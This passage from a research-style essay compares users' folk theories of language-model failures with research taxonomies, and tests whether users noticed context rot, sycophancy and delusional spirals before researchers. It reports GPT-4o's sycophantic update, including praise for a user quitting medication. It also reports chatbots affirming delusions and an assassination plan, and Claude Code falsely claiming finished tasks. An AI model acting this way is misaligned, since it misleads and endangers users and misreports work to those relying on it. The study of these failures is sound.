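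The taxonomy divides "hallucination" into six patterns because Beyer thinks they call for different responses. In Interpolation Error, the model fills a gap in its knowledge with something plausible, and more source material should help. In Retrieval Contamination, it brings in associations from its training that don't apply, and more material could make the problem worse. The other four patterns are details that get less accurate as an output grows longer, equal confidence in facts and guesses, partial analysis presented as complete, and a habit of confirming an answer when asked to check it. Most users would probably recognise at least some of these.

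Beyer acknowledges that the evidence comes from one user and one project, that nobody has measured agreement, and that a mistake was recorded only if it was annoying enough to make Beyer stop work. A more serious problem is that Beyer developed the taxonomy partly by asking the model to identify its mistakes, even though one of the 22 patterns, Retrospective Coherence Bias, is a model's tendency to invent a tidy explanation for its own mistake after the fact. This makes the types of cause less credible than the descriptions of symptoms. A user also can't run the experiments needed to tell whether a pattern comes from training data or from a model's architecture. Beyer's work is best read as an unusually careful set of folk theories by a heavy user.

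### How much the procedure can change the result

Researchers can also mistake a product of their method for a fact about models. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) set out to measure how often twelve models suffered from "Compositional Collapse", in which a model notices a necessary part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. A rival category, "Reasoning Drift", covered solutions that start correctly before a later step introduces an error that spreads. Two more categories covered broken formatting and everything else. A language model, called the inspector, looked for evidence of each category in 2,316 attempts at school-level maths problems in eleven languages.

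Of the 1,546 failures, 50.1% had evidence for more than one category, nearly always Collapse and Drift together. The same mistake can fit both categories, as when a model mentions a discount and later leaves it out, which drops part of the problem and introduces a late error that spreads. But Beesetty's software assigned only one label per failure, so it tested for the categories in a fixed order and stopped at the first match.

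Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models when it was tested for first. When Beesetty tested for Drift first and changed nothing else, Drift was the most common in eleven of them. Across all the test orders that could affect the result, Collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%.

Native speakers of the eleven languages then judged 179 of the transcripts. They agreed with the inspector almost perfectly about which answers were correct (kappa 0.932). But among the 142 answers that the speakers judged wrong, the inspector found Collapse in 94 and the speakers in 52, and their verdicts matched on only 50.7%. Chance would have produced 45.7% agreement, so kappa was (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or about 0.09.

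The category itself was usable, since a second group of native speakers agreed with the first at 0.659 on the 121 cases where both gave a definite answer. The problem was mostly the inspector's instructions, which defined the category slightly more broadly and told the inspector to look for evidence of every failure mode. When Beesetty gave the same model the instructions written for humans, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the cases where it gave a definite label.

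Translation errors caused some of the supposed reasoning failures. In the English version of two problems, one character's puppies had spots, but the Bengali and Chinese translations left this out. For one of these problems, the answer key still required 89%, while the translated text supported 11%. Every model got both problems wrong in both languages. The inspector recorded Collapse in 27 of these 32 cases, compared with four and eight for the two groups of speakers. One speaker volunteered that the model had counted the puppies as unspotted because the text never mentioned spots.

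Beesetty studied eight kinds of maths problem and one custom category, and presents the wider lesson as a hypothesis about other taxonomies. Still, the recommended checks take little effort: reporting how often categories overlap, reversing the order of the tests, having people label a sample, and reading the cases behind any one-sided disagreement. Comparing users' complaints with a taxonomy is a further reason to allow several labels per failure, because with only one, a user could seem wrong just because the software tested for another category first.

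### Matching a folk theory to a category

A researcher should match a folk theory's symptom, cause and remedy to research categories separately. Software engineers already separate cause from symptom. Taraghi and colleagues, for example, distinguish a fault, which is an incorrect piece of a program, from the failure that may result when somebody uses the program.

The theory "you prompted it wrong" can be separated into a symptom, a cause and a remedy. The symptom matches one of Song and colleagues' robustness issues, in which two prompts that mean the same thing get different answers. The user thinks the prompt caused the failure, while the researchers blame the model. The user's remedy, rewording the request, may work whichever of them is right.

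To compare a user's theory with research categories, a researcher first restates the complaint without its explanation. For example, "it forgot" becomes "the date format changed." The researcher then looks for every category whose definition covers that event, and notes whether the definition includes a cause, whether that cause agrees with the user's, and what remedy would follow. A second person should repeat the matching independently so that the two can measure their agreement with kappa.

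Researchers have long made similar comparisons in folk biology. *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996) describes this field as the study of how people understand plants and animals, and how that understanding varies with culture, experience and expertise. The anthropologist Brent Berlin, who worked with Tzeltal speakers in Mexico, compared folk names for living things with scientific species and distinguished three outcomes. A name may correspond to exactly one species, it may cover several (which Berlin called underdifferentiation), or several names may refer to a single species (overdifferentiation).

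Exact matches between folk and scientific categories can be common. Jared Diamond reported in 1966 that 85% of the 110 kinds of bird named by the Fore people of Papua New Guinea corresponded perfectly to scientific ones. Other folk names have both a broad and a narrow meaning. In one of Berlin's examples, the Navajo word *kat* covers three species of juniper but can also mean the common juniper alone.

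All three outcomes have counterparts in complaints about AI. "It says what you want to hear" corresponds closely to sycophancy, at least as a symptom. "Hallucination" resembles *kat* because some people use it for any false answer and others only for invented facts, so a researcher has to find out which sense a user intended. An example of overdifferentiation is a user who calls an agent "lazy" when it skips half of a request and "careless" when it gets the format wrong. In MAST, both could count as disobeying the task specification.

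A user's theory can differ from researchers' categories without being mistaken. In 1997, Douglas Medin and colleagues asked different kinds of tree experts in the Chicago area to sort trees. Taxonomists and park maintenance workers both relied on the trees' form, though they weighted particular features differently. Landscape workers also knew trees well, but they had a different job to do and grouped trees by what they were useful for.

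Beyer sorts failures much as the landscapers sorted trees. One of the 22 patterns, Prior Decay, covers earlier instructions that have less effect as a conversation grows. It combines three categories from a more technical taxonomy: context loss, context-boundary degradation and multi-step reasoning drift. Beyer groups them because the user can respond to all three by keeping the instructions in a permanent document. An engineer repairing the system would want to keep them separate.

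Medin's group also found that the landscape workers did not rely on their practical groupings when they reasoned about what different trees had in common, although the other experts' reasoning did follow how they had sorted the trees. Researchers studying a user's beliefs about failures should therefore ask for predictions as well as labels. Someone who calls every false answer a hallucination may still expect invented references in one situation and bad arithmetic in another.

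The analogy is limited because biologists broadly agree about which birds belong to which species, while AI failures have no comparable standard and research taxonomies differ from one another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares MAST with a new taxonomy for agents that keep their information private from one another. The matches are approximate, and several new modes can correspond to one MAST mode. Some of the new modes, such as failing to discover another agent's useful capability, have no equivalent in MAST. Three MAST modes, including loss of conversation history, have no equivalent in the new taxonomy because they assume that the agents share a process. A researcher therefore has to check both the folk theory and the taxonomy for missing categories, and compare the theory with more than one taxonomy before deciding that it has no counterpart.

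Once a folk theory has been matched with research, it can anticipate, contradict or miss a finding. It anticipates the finding if users stated it before researchers had the evidence. Showing this requires dated records from both users and researchers. It contradicts the finding if the two can't both be true, and misses it if users have nothing that corresponds to it. Users can also anticipate a symptom but not its cause. For example, people who noticed early on that chatbots lose track of long conversations had not necessarily worked out why.

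### "It forgets" in three taxonomies

Three taxonomies classify the programmer's complaint differently. The remedies in the table are the ones that would most naturally follow from the categories.

| Taxonomy | Nearest category | Symptom | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's characteristics | Valid and reliable | Matches | None given | Keep testing and monitoring the system |
| MAST | Loss of conversation history, conversation reset, or disobeying the task specification | Matches one or more of the three | Partly matches for lost history | Restore the missing text, or check the output against the instructions |
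| Song and colleagues' survey | Limited working memory, especially proactive interference | Matches | Partly conflicts | Remove outdated text |

NIST uses a standard definition of reliability, the ability to perform as required "for a given time interval, under given conditions". An assistant that follows the agreed format for an hour and then stops has failed by that definition. The definition would help a company decide whether a product is fit for use, but it doesn't explain why the assistant stopped following the format.

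"It forgets" could describe several failures that MAST classifies separately. The closest to what the programmer has in mind is loss of conversation history, in which an agent's context is unexpectedly cut short, so it disregards recent exchanges and returns to an earlier state. A conversation reset is an unwarranted restart of the dialogue, which would probably lose more than a date format. If the agreed format was still in the model's context, the failure was disobedience, and "forgot" is the wrong explanation. The match is also loose because Cemri and colleagues studied teams of agents, while the programmer was working with a single assistant.

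Song and colleagues use the psychological term "working memory" for a model's ability to hold and manipulate information over short periods. They report that models are far more prone than people to proactive interference, in which earlier information disrupts the retrieval of newer updates. Suppose the project began with dates written day first, and the programmer and the assistant later agreed to put the year first. If the model goes back to the day-first format, it may have both versions in its context window and be unable to set the old one aside, rather than having forgotten the new one.

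Microsoft's list includes session context contamination, in which an adversary introduces something early in a session that biases the later steps. The symptoms could resemble what the programmer saw, but the cause is different because nobody was attacking the programmer.

The full text that reached the model would help decide between these explanations. If the agreed format was missing, the harness had probably cut or summarised that part of the conversation. If the text contained both formats and the model used the older one, interference is the better explanation. If it contained only the agreed format, the model failed to follow an instruction it still had. The programmer usually can't see that text, but can scroll up and check whether the wrong format appeared earlier in the chat.

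## Which failures did users notice before researchers measured them?

Whether users appear to have noticed a failure first depends on which dates are compared. Almost any old complaint looks early beside the newest paper on the subject, and every complaint looks late beside an old paper that defines the failure broadly enough. A fairer test uses three dates for each failure: the first public report by a user, the first description by researchers, and the first measurement of how often or how badly the failure occurs.

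Users anticipated the finding if they reported the failure before researchers had either described or measured it. If researchers had described the failure but not yet measured it, users may still have supplied the first evidence that it mattered in practice. If researchers had already done both, users found at most a new instance of a known failure.

A user's report must be dated and specific enough to be wrong. "It got dumber" is too vague because it would fit almost any later discovery. Each date shows only the latest that users could have first noticed a failure, since someone may have written the same thing earlier in a place nobody has looked. It also helps to look at the conditions that trigger the failure, along with the symptom and the remedy.

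### Decline over long conversations

The term "context rot" comes from a user. On 18 June 2025, Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, credited it to a comment by Workaccount2 on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Workaccount2 wrote that a model's output gets worse as its context grows, especially if the context fills up with distractions and dead ends. With Google's Gemini 2.5, Workaccount2 noticed the decline at around 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), even when the material was good. The user's remedy was to summarize regularly and give the latest summary to a fresh instance of the model.

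The term spread quickly. By 29 June Willison had linked to an article by Drew Breunig that split context rot into four patterns: an error that the model keeps referring back to, a context so long that the model neglects its training, superfluous information that makes the answer worse, and conflicting information. On 14 July Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, released *Context Rot*, a technical report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025). Two months later hamel.dev's *P6* (2025), a page from a course on evaluating language models, credited Hong with coining the term. By June 2026 the term had appeared in the title of a research paper on search agents, *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026).

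But researchers had measured the decline before it had this name. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues published their results in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* in May 2025, and acknowledged that some users were already acting on the problem. They cite a Reddit thread in which users of Cursor, a programming environment built around language models, recommended starting new chats "whenever they can".

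ExplainThis's Cursor guide, *2-7 Using the Single Context Principle to Ensure High-Quality Responses* (19 April 2025), also describes an assistant that has spent an hour on a login problem and suddenly proposes changing the database. The guide attributes this to too much context in the chat window. In *When to Start a New Composer?*, a post on Cursor's own forum, devgrinder credits Claude with teaching the same habit of restarting, but the post is undated and so can't show that users noticed the problem first. Users had therefore described the symptom, a trigger and a remedy only about three weeks before researchers published their measurement, and the study, which covered more than 200,000 simulated conversations, must have been under way by then.

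Users had run into trouble in long chats two years earlier. In February 2023 Microsoft opened its Bing search chatbot to a limited group of testers, who soon posted bizarre exchanges. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* describes one from Reddit in which the chatbot insisted that it was still 2022 and told the user, "You have not been a good user." On 17 February Prakash (2023) reported in Fortune that Bing could become testy if someone talked to it for long enough.

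In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the chatbot's first week, Microsoft explained that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or give unhelpful replies in the wrong tone, partly because very long sessions confused the model. Microsoft then capped sessions at five turns and gave users a broom icon for clearing the context. In another post, it admitted that such long sessions would not typically come up in its internal testing. Many testers responded to the cap by asking Microsoft to bring back longer chats.

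The Bing testers supplied the evidence, while Microsoft, which could compare sessions, supplied most of the explanation and the remedy. The testers complained more about strange and hostile replies than about the gradual decline in work quality seen in context rot. Their February 2023 reports therefore count as the first user reports of context rot only on a generous reading.

In July 2023, Liu, Lin and colleagues published a related result in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Models did best when it came at the beginning or end. With 20 or 30 documents and the answer in the worst position, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored lower than the 56.1% it achieved with no documents. So researchers knew two years before anyone wrote "context rot" that a model may fail to use text in its context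 window. But they had not tested conversations, where the text includes the model's own earlier mistakes.

### What goes wrong in a long chat

Laban and colleagues took tasks with complete instructions and had a simulated user reveal them one piece at a time. In one example, a child can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model that answers at this point will give three hours as the answer. The next message adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, so the correct answer is five hours, but the earlier answer remains in the text the model works from.

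Across 15 models and six tasks, splitting the instruction across several messages lowered performance by an average of 39% compared with giving it all at once. Putting the same pieces into one message preserved 95.1% of the original performance, so the rewording does not explain the drop. Most of the loss came from unreliability. Results in the best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between the best and worst runs of the same task more than doubled. The models tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and then rely on those guesses.

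These results support the users' remedy, but they show that performance can decline even in a two-turn chat if the user reveals the requirements gradually. The two models tested on a translation task, where they could handle each new batch of sentences separately, showed no such decline. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new chat. Workaccount2 described much the same routine a month later.

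Length alone can also harm performance. Hong and colleagues hid a sentence in a long text, asked a question that it answered, and kept both the same while they added irrelevant material. All 18 models became less reliable as the text grew. Adding sentences that resembled the answer reduced reliability further. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, for example, the text might also contain advice from a college professor. This fits Workaccount2's remark about distractions, although the decline varied too much between models and tasks for 100,000 tokens to be a general threshold. The position of the hidden sentence made no notable difference, so the effect Liu and colleagues found cannot explain the result. Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that models need help to find the relevant text, but it published the code to repeat the tests.

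Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) addressed the forum complaints in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* They quote one user who thought that a chat gives its best quality for only three to five responses, after which "you need to start over". The researchers gave four models either the full history of real conversations or a reduced version, and had GPT-5 judge the replies. Replacing each of the model's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as or better than keeping the full replies. Deleting the whole history made the answers much worse, so starting over is good advice mainly for people who bring a summary of the earlier chat.

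The researchers also found part of the cause. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used one data analysis method and later asked for code that used another. The model carried over a setting that belonged only to the first method, which introduced a bug. When the researchers removed the model's earlier reply from the context, it wrote correct code. They call this "context pollution", which is close to Workaccount2's claim that models "poison their own context". Workaccount2 had therefore identified part of the cause, as well as a symptom and a remedy.

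*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, November 2026) examines how fast the decline can be and whether anything gives warning of it. In one experiment, models had to track things such as budgets and warehouse stock for 100 turns and answer a question at each turn. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Harder questions did not cause the drop, since accuracy over the last 80 turns was still only 10% to 14% in conversations where the questions stayed easy. In those conversations, it was 82% to 86% when the model received only an exact summary of the current state and the new message instead of the full history.

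Şenol also monitored the quality of the replies in ways that don't require knowing the right answer. Over the conversation, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08, but the coherence of its reasoning fell only from 0.54 to 0.47, and the similarity between repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98. These measures gave little warning because a model that has the wrong stock count can still reason from it coherently and consistently. A user who judges answers by how they read would probably get little warning either.

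These numbers may not hold in an ordinary chat. Şenol used fairly small or old models and tasks with exact answers, and a program that always knew the correct state wrote the summaries. A summary written by the user or the model would probably help less. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the model's earlier replies from the effect of length, because the summary removed those replies and shortened the conversation at the same time.

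Stronger models can also get worse as a conversation continues. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on conversations built from real patients' questions, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 out of 100 between the first question and the second, though harder follow-up questions could explain some of the drop. *FronTalk* (2026) tested models on building web pages through conversation and found that only some declined with length, while most forgot earlier instructions. Those that forgot included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which declined relatively little with length. "The chat is too long" and "it forgets" can therefore describe different problems, even when users respond to both by starting a new chat.

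### The GPT-4o update

Researchers measured sycophancy long before users noticed it. *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites Perez and colleagues (2022) and Sharma and colleagues (first published in 2023) as evidence of sycophancy. OpenAI also knew about the problem by February 2025, when its staff told The Verge that eliminating sycophancy was a priority, according to Ars Technica's *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot's relentlessly positive tone* (2025).

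OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 27 March. On 21 April, four days before a later update made the chatbot's flattery notorious, eWeek published *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem*, which describes Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes about ChatGPT being relentlessly cheerful and failing to challenge even users' worst ideas.

OpenAI finished rolling out the next update on Friday 25 April. Users posted many examples of its behaviour on social media (Fortune, 2025), and by the following Tuesday chief executive Sam Altman had promised a fix (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*). In one of the more serious examples, a Reddit user told ChatGPT about a plan to stop taking medication, and it replied "I am so proud of you", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025).

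OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's timeline. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company was monitoring internal signals as well as user feedback, so public complaints may not have been decisive.

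According to the same account, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in its A/B test, a trial in which a small number of users receive the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. No pre-launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive test results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

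Users' ratings had probably contributed to the problem. OpenAI trained the update with a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. The written complaints contained information that the ratings had missed, since people can approve of individual flattering replies and still object once they see the overall pattern.

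Users were right about the symptom and its timing, but their explanations were less well supported. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user quoted the chatbot as telling someone "You are divine and chosen", and called the behaviour manipulation. OpenAI attributed the behaviour to several changes that each looked beneficial but went wrong in combination. This was the company's own early assessment, and outsiders could not check it, but it fits the rollback better than a deliberate plan does. In an earlier, shorter notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

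The rollback removed one bad version but did not fix sycophancy in general. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. More than a year later, Kondrup and colleagues tested nine models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3, by adding misleading material to questions from existing tests. One geometry problem came with the false note that "the area is 0". Such additions, together with simulated conversations, considerably lowered performance on three of the four tests.

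### Delusional spirals

A delusional spiral is a long series of exchanges in which a false belief grows while the chatbot affirms and elaborates it. An early case became public through a criminal court, which decided it in 2023. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail spent weeks discussing a plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II with "Sarai", a companion on the app Replika, and later went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. The chatbot had affirmed his belief that he was a trained assassin and said that the plan could work. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) discusses the case.

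Many more reports appeared in 2025. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), dated 30 July, responded to a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill about chatbot answers that had sent people "spiraling". OpenAI had already warned in May that the withdrawn GPT-4o update could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. It was also researching emotional reliance but had not yet added it to its pre-launch checks. Osler's philosophical account followed in August. Clinicians may have raised the possibility before any of this, so the dates do not establish that users or their families were first.

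*Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who had been through such spirals. The Stanford-led team recruited them from an online community for people with this experience and began the interviews, which lasted 60 to 90 minutes each, in November 2025. Some participants had developed supposed discoveries with the chatbot in fields such as quantum physics and cryptography. Others had formed romantic attachments to it, come to believe it was sentient, or seen themselves as a saviour. One recalled, "The Tao was speaking directly to me."

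Participants' explanations combined the chatbot's behaviour with their own circumstances. One described it as "planting seeds of grandiosity", and another thought that it played on the desire for discovery, visibility and validation. Someone else mentioned a midlife crisis. They worked out these theories afterwards; during the spiral, participants had dismissed the concerns of relatives and others around them who could see the change. One had asked the chatbot that was feeding the belief to help analyse the spiral.

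Osler offers a possible mechanism. A notebook can store a false belief, but a chatbot can also respond to it as another person might, and its agreement makes the belief seem shared. This philosophical argument does not show how often the process occurs or who is at risk. Yang and colleagues suggest that individual vulnerabilities and the model's behaviour both contribute. They also question the labels "delusion" and "psychosis", because people use them to describe such varied experiences.

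Neither the nine interviews nor the fifteen the team had completed by April 2026 can show how common spirals are. The interviews are good evidence of what a spiral can be like but weak evidence of what causes one, because everyone in the study belonged to a community of people who recognised that something had gone wrong. The study therefore left out people still in a spiral and people who talked to a chatbot just as intensely without harm.

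### The dates side by side

| Failure | Public report, no later than | Research description, no later than | Measurement, no later than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline over long conversations | February 2023 for Bing's strange replies, April 2025 for coding chats | July 2023 for long documents, May 2025 for conversations | July 2023 for long documents, May 2025 for conversations |
| Sycophancy in general | April 2025 | 2022 | 2023 |
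| The GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 | April 2025, within days | May 2025, by OpenAI | No figures in OpenAI's account |
| Delusional spirals | 2023 in a court case, July 2025 in press reports of several users | August 2025, by Osler | No rate from the interviews by Yang and colleagues |

Users can claim to have noticed a failure before researchers measured it only in the first row, and only if long documents and long conversations are treated as different problems. That distinction is reasonable because much of the trouble in conversations comes from the model's own replies, which the document tests didn't include.

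### The theories nobody quotes

Even a user explanation that clearly predates the research confirming it may prove little, because forums produce many explanations and people later quote the ones that research has confirmed. The others look more like those in *ChatGPT forgets everything after a few hours?*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum. One participant had always assumed that ChatGPT remembered a certain number of words, but noticed it losing the topic after a break of several hours and concluded that time mattered more. Another noticed that it forgot faster when it typed slowly, blamed overloaded servers, and suspected a memory leak. The first objected that an overloaded service should give the same answers, only later.

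The word-count idea comes closest to how a context window works, and it was the one this participant abandoned. Someone who quoted only the sentence about word count could present the thread as an early discovery of the context window. The participants may also have been right that ChatGPT had a fault that week, but they could not check this from outside. Meanwhile, the participant who believed in a time limit had started pasting the relevant text into every new request, which works whether the cause is time, server load or a word limit.

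A fair score would count every theory a forum produced in a fixed period before the research appeared. If users offered 40 explanations of forgetting and two held up, users would have had the right answer first, but anyone reading the forum at the time would have had to pick those two out of the 40. The history of "context rot" doesn't include such a count.

Some theories would also be hard to score. In late 2023 users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the behaviour was not intentional (Fortune, 2024). Yet in February 2024 Sam Altman announced an update after which ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy". OpenAI had accepted that the problem existed but denied the most obvious cause, a recent change to the model.

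Users' claims to have noticed a failure need to be excluded if they were made after the finding was public. When kellyhongsn, who works on research at Chroma, posted the company's report on Hacker News, one reader replied, "I've definitely noticed this anecdotally." That may be true, but a reader who had noticed nothing before seeing the report could have written the same sentence.

The objection is weaker against the complaints about GPT-4o. Many people reported the same symptom within days, and OpenAI confirmed it the same week, so nobody had to search old threads for a lucky guess. The objection also loses some force against Workaccount2's comment, because Willison singled it out almost four weeks before Chroma published its tests, so the results could not have influenced his choice.

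## Are users right when they say a model has got worse?

Users may say "they nerfed it" for any of three reasons. The company may have changed the model itself. It may have kept the model but changed the harness or the servers that run it. Or the company may have changed nothing, and the user now expects more or asks harder questions.

A fixed set of tasks would help tell these explanations apart. If the model has changed, it should do worse on those tasks both in an app and through the API, which lets programmers connect their own software to a model directly. If the fault lies in an app's settings or instructions, the same model should do as well as before through the API. A fault in the servers could affect both routes, so it is easy to mistake for a change in the model. If only the person judging has changed, the results should stay the same. Most users have no such tasks saved from before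 the supposed decline, so most arguments about nerfing end without an answer. An argument about Claude Code in spring 2026 got further than most because a user had kept logs and the company eventually published an explanation.

### The Claude Code complaints

By mid-April 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent had spent weeks discussing on X, GitHub and Reddit why Claude suddenly seemed worse. Axios reported in *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* that many suspected the company of weakening it to control costs, or to free computing power for Mythos, a stronger model it was testing.

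The best-known complaint was a post on Claude Code's GitHub page, which PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* attributed to Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. Laurenzo wrote that Claude had been good in January but now ignored instructions, suggested incorrect fixes and claimed to have finished tasks that it hadn't. Laurenzo filed the post on 2 April, and it drew more than 2,200 reactions within days, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*.

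Unlike most complaints of this kind, this one came with data. The analysis, also published as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), used the logs of Ben Vanik, a programmer who worked with Laurenzo. The logs covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as opening a file or running a command. Claude read 6.6 files for every file it edited until 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of its edits made to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and Vanik interrupted it about six times as often per tool call.

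Vanik blamed a reduction in "extended thinking", the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Anthropic had begun to hide this text from users in early March, so Vanik couldn't measure it directly. But each block of reasoning came with a signature, a string of characters whose length closely tracked that of the reasoning wherever both were visible (a correlation of 0.971). Vanik estimated from the signatures that the typical block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February, before Anthropic hid any of the reasoning.

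Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny on 6 April. Cherny said that the new setting hid the reasoning but did not reduce it. However, Cherny did not dispute that reasoning had become shorter, and named two changes that could have contributed. Since the launch of Opus 4.6 on 9 February, Claude had decided how long to reason, and since 3 March, Claude Code had used medium effort by default. Users could reverse both changes.

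Vanik replied in the same thread that the reasoning was still shallow even with effort set to maximum and the February change switched off. Vanik took this as a sign of "a silently-introduced limitation of the subscription plan".

### How much the logs could prove

Reads per edit is a better measure than a feeling that Claude has become lazy, because anyone with the logs can recount it and a user's rising expectations can't change how many files an agent opens. But the comparison has serious weaknesses, beginning with the "before" period. Most of the January logs were gone, so the baseline is the two weeks from 30 January to 12 February. According to the analysis, 72 edits in that period, or 6.2% of the total, were made without a prior read. That implies a total of only about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 for the period in March by the same calculation.

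Vanik was also using Claude differently by then. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time, on two parts of a single software project. In March, Vanik ran five to ten or more at a time across ten projects, and monthly requests to the model rose from 1,498 to 119,341. About a quarter of the March requests came from agents that other agents had started. An agent doing different work might well read fewer files per edit even if the model hadn't changed. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ratio had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before Vanik scaled up, although there is comparatively little data for that week.

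One of the most striking figures is probably an artefact. Vanik wrote a script that stopped Claude from quitting early or disowning errors, and it intervened 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and zero times before. But Vanik wrote the script in response to this behaviour, adding each phrase after a specific incident, so the earlier count may be zero just because the script wasn't running yet.

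The analysis also tested a popular theory that Claude got worse during US business hours, when demand was supposedly highest. But in the weeks after 8 March, estimated reasoning was 17.7% shorter outside working hours. The analysis still concluded that Anthropic was probably rationing reasoning according to load, because the difference between the best and worst hours had grown from 2.6-fold to 8.8-fold. The best hour, 1am, had only 13 blocks of reasoning. Excluding that hour and another with only 50 blocks brings the difference back to about 2.6-fold.

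Claude had written the analysis, which may explain why the counts are so thorough and why each one is so readily presented as support for the same conclusion. Axios reported that the analyst Patrick Moorhead had also asked Claude about the complaints, and Claude told him the "secret nerfing" story overstated what had happened. Neither conclusion is strong evidence, because Claude can't observe Anthropic's servers. Vanik's counts are useful because they don't depend on Claude's opinion of itself.

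### What Anthropic found

On 23 April, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The table also lists the two earlier changes that Cherny had discussed.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | What users might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 decides how long to reason | From 9 February | Less reasoning before some actions |
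| Claude Code hides the reasoning | Phased in from 5 to 12 March | Nothing to read while Claude works |
| Default effort drops from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster but somewhat weaker work |
| A bug keeps deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool, usage limits that run out sooner |
| Hidden instructions limit the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

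The company lowered the default effort because Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort had led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. It announced the change in an in-product dialog, and most users kept the new setting. It later called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it.

The bug was in a change meant to reduce the processing needed to resume old sessions. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the earlier reasoning once. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. Claude still had a record of what it had done, but less and less of the reasoning behind it. It also had to reprocess more text on each turn, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. Users who said Claude had become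 forgetful were therefore almost literally right, at least about its reasoning.

Whether users encountered this bug depended on how they worked. Willison (2026) counted 11 open sessions that he had left for an hour or more, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones. Someone who started a new session for every task would never have triggered the bug, and could honestly have reported that nothing was wrong.

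Anthropic's staff didn't notice the problems at first either. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug, and it passed code reviews, automated tests and everyday use inside the company. Anthropic had also tested the length limits for several weeks. One test showed a 3% drop only when Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and used a broader set of tests. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked inconsistent and, in early March, much like ordinary variation in feedback. Anthropic said it was able to find the problems because users sent in reports or posted reproducible examples.

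### Scoring the theory

The users were right that Claude Code had got worse for many of them, in several of the ways they described.

These users were wrong about the model if Anthropic's account is accurate. The company says the API was unaffected, and Willison also concluded that the fault was in the harness. But Anthropic had openly released a new model, Opus 4.6, in February, so some people who compared March with January were comparing two models and may have preferred the older one. This could also explain complaints from people who used Claude outside Claude Code. In the thread under bcherny's reply, nrds reported that Claude had become unusable in a different coding harness, which nrds had used since December with almost no relevant change. Another commenter reported the same decline in GitHub's Copilot. These few anecdotes don't disprove Anthropic's account, but the three changes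 to its own products can't explain them.

They can't explain the beginning of Vanik's decline either, because none of the three started before 4 March. The new model, its freedom to decide how long to reason, and the small amount of data from February are all possible reasons. Anthropic's April account doesn't discuss that freedom, although Cherny had named it as a likely influence on reasoning length.

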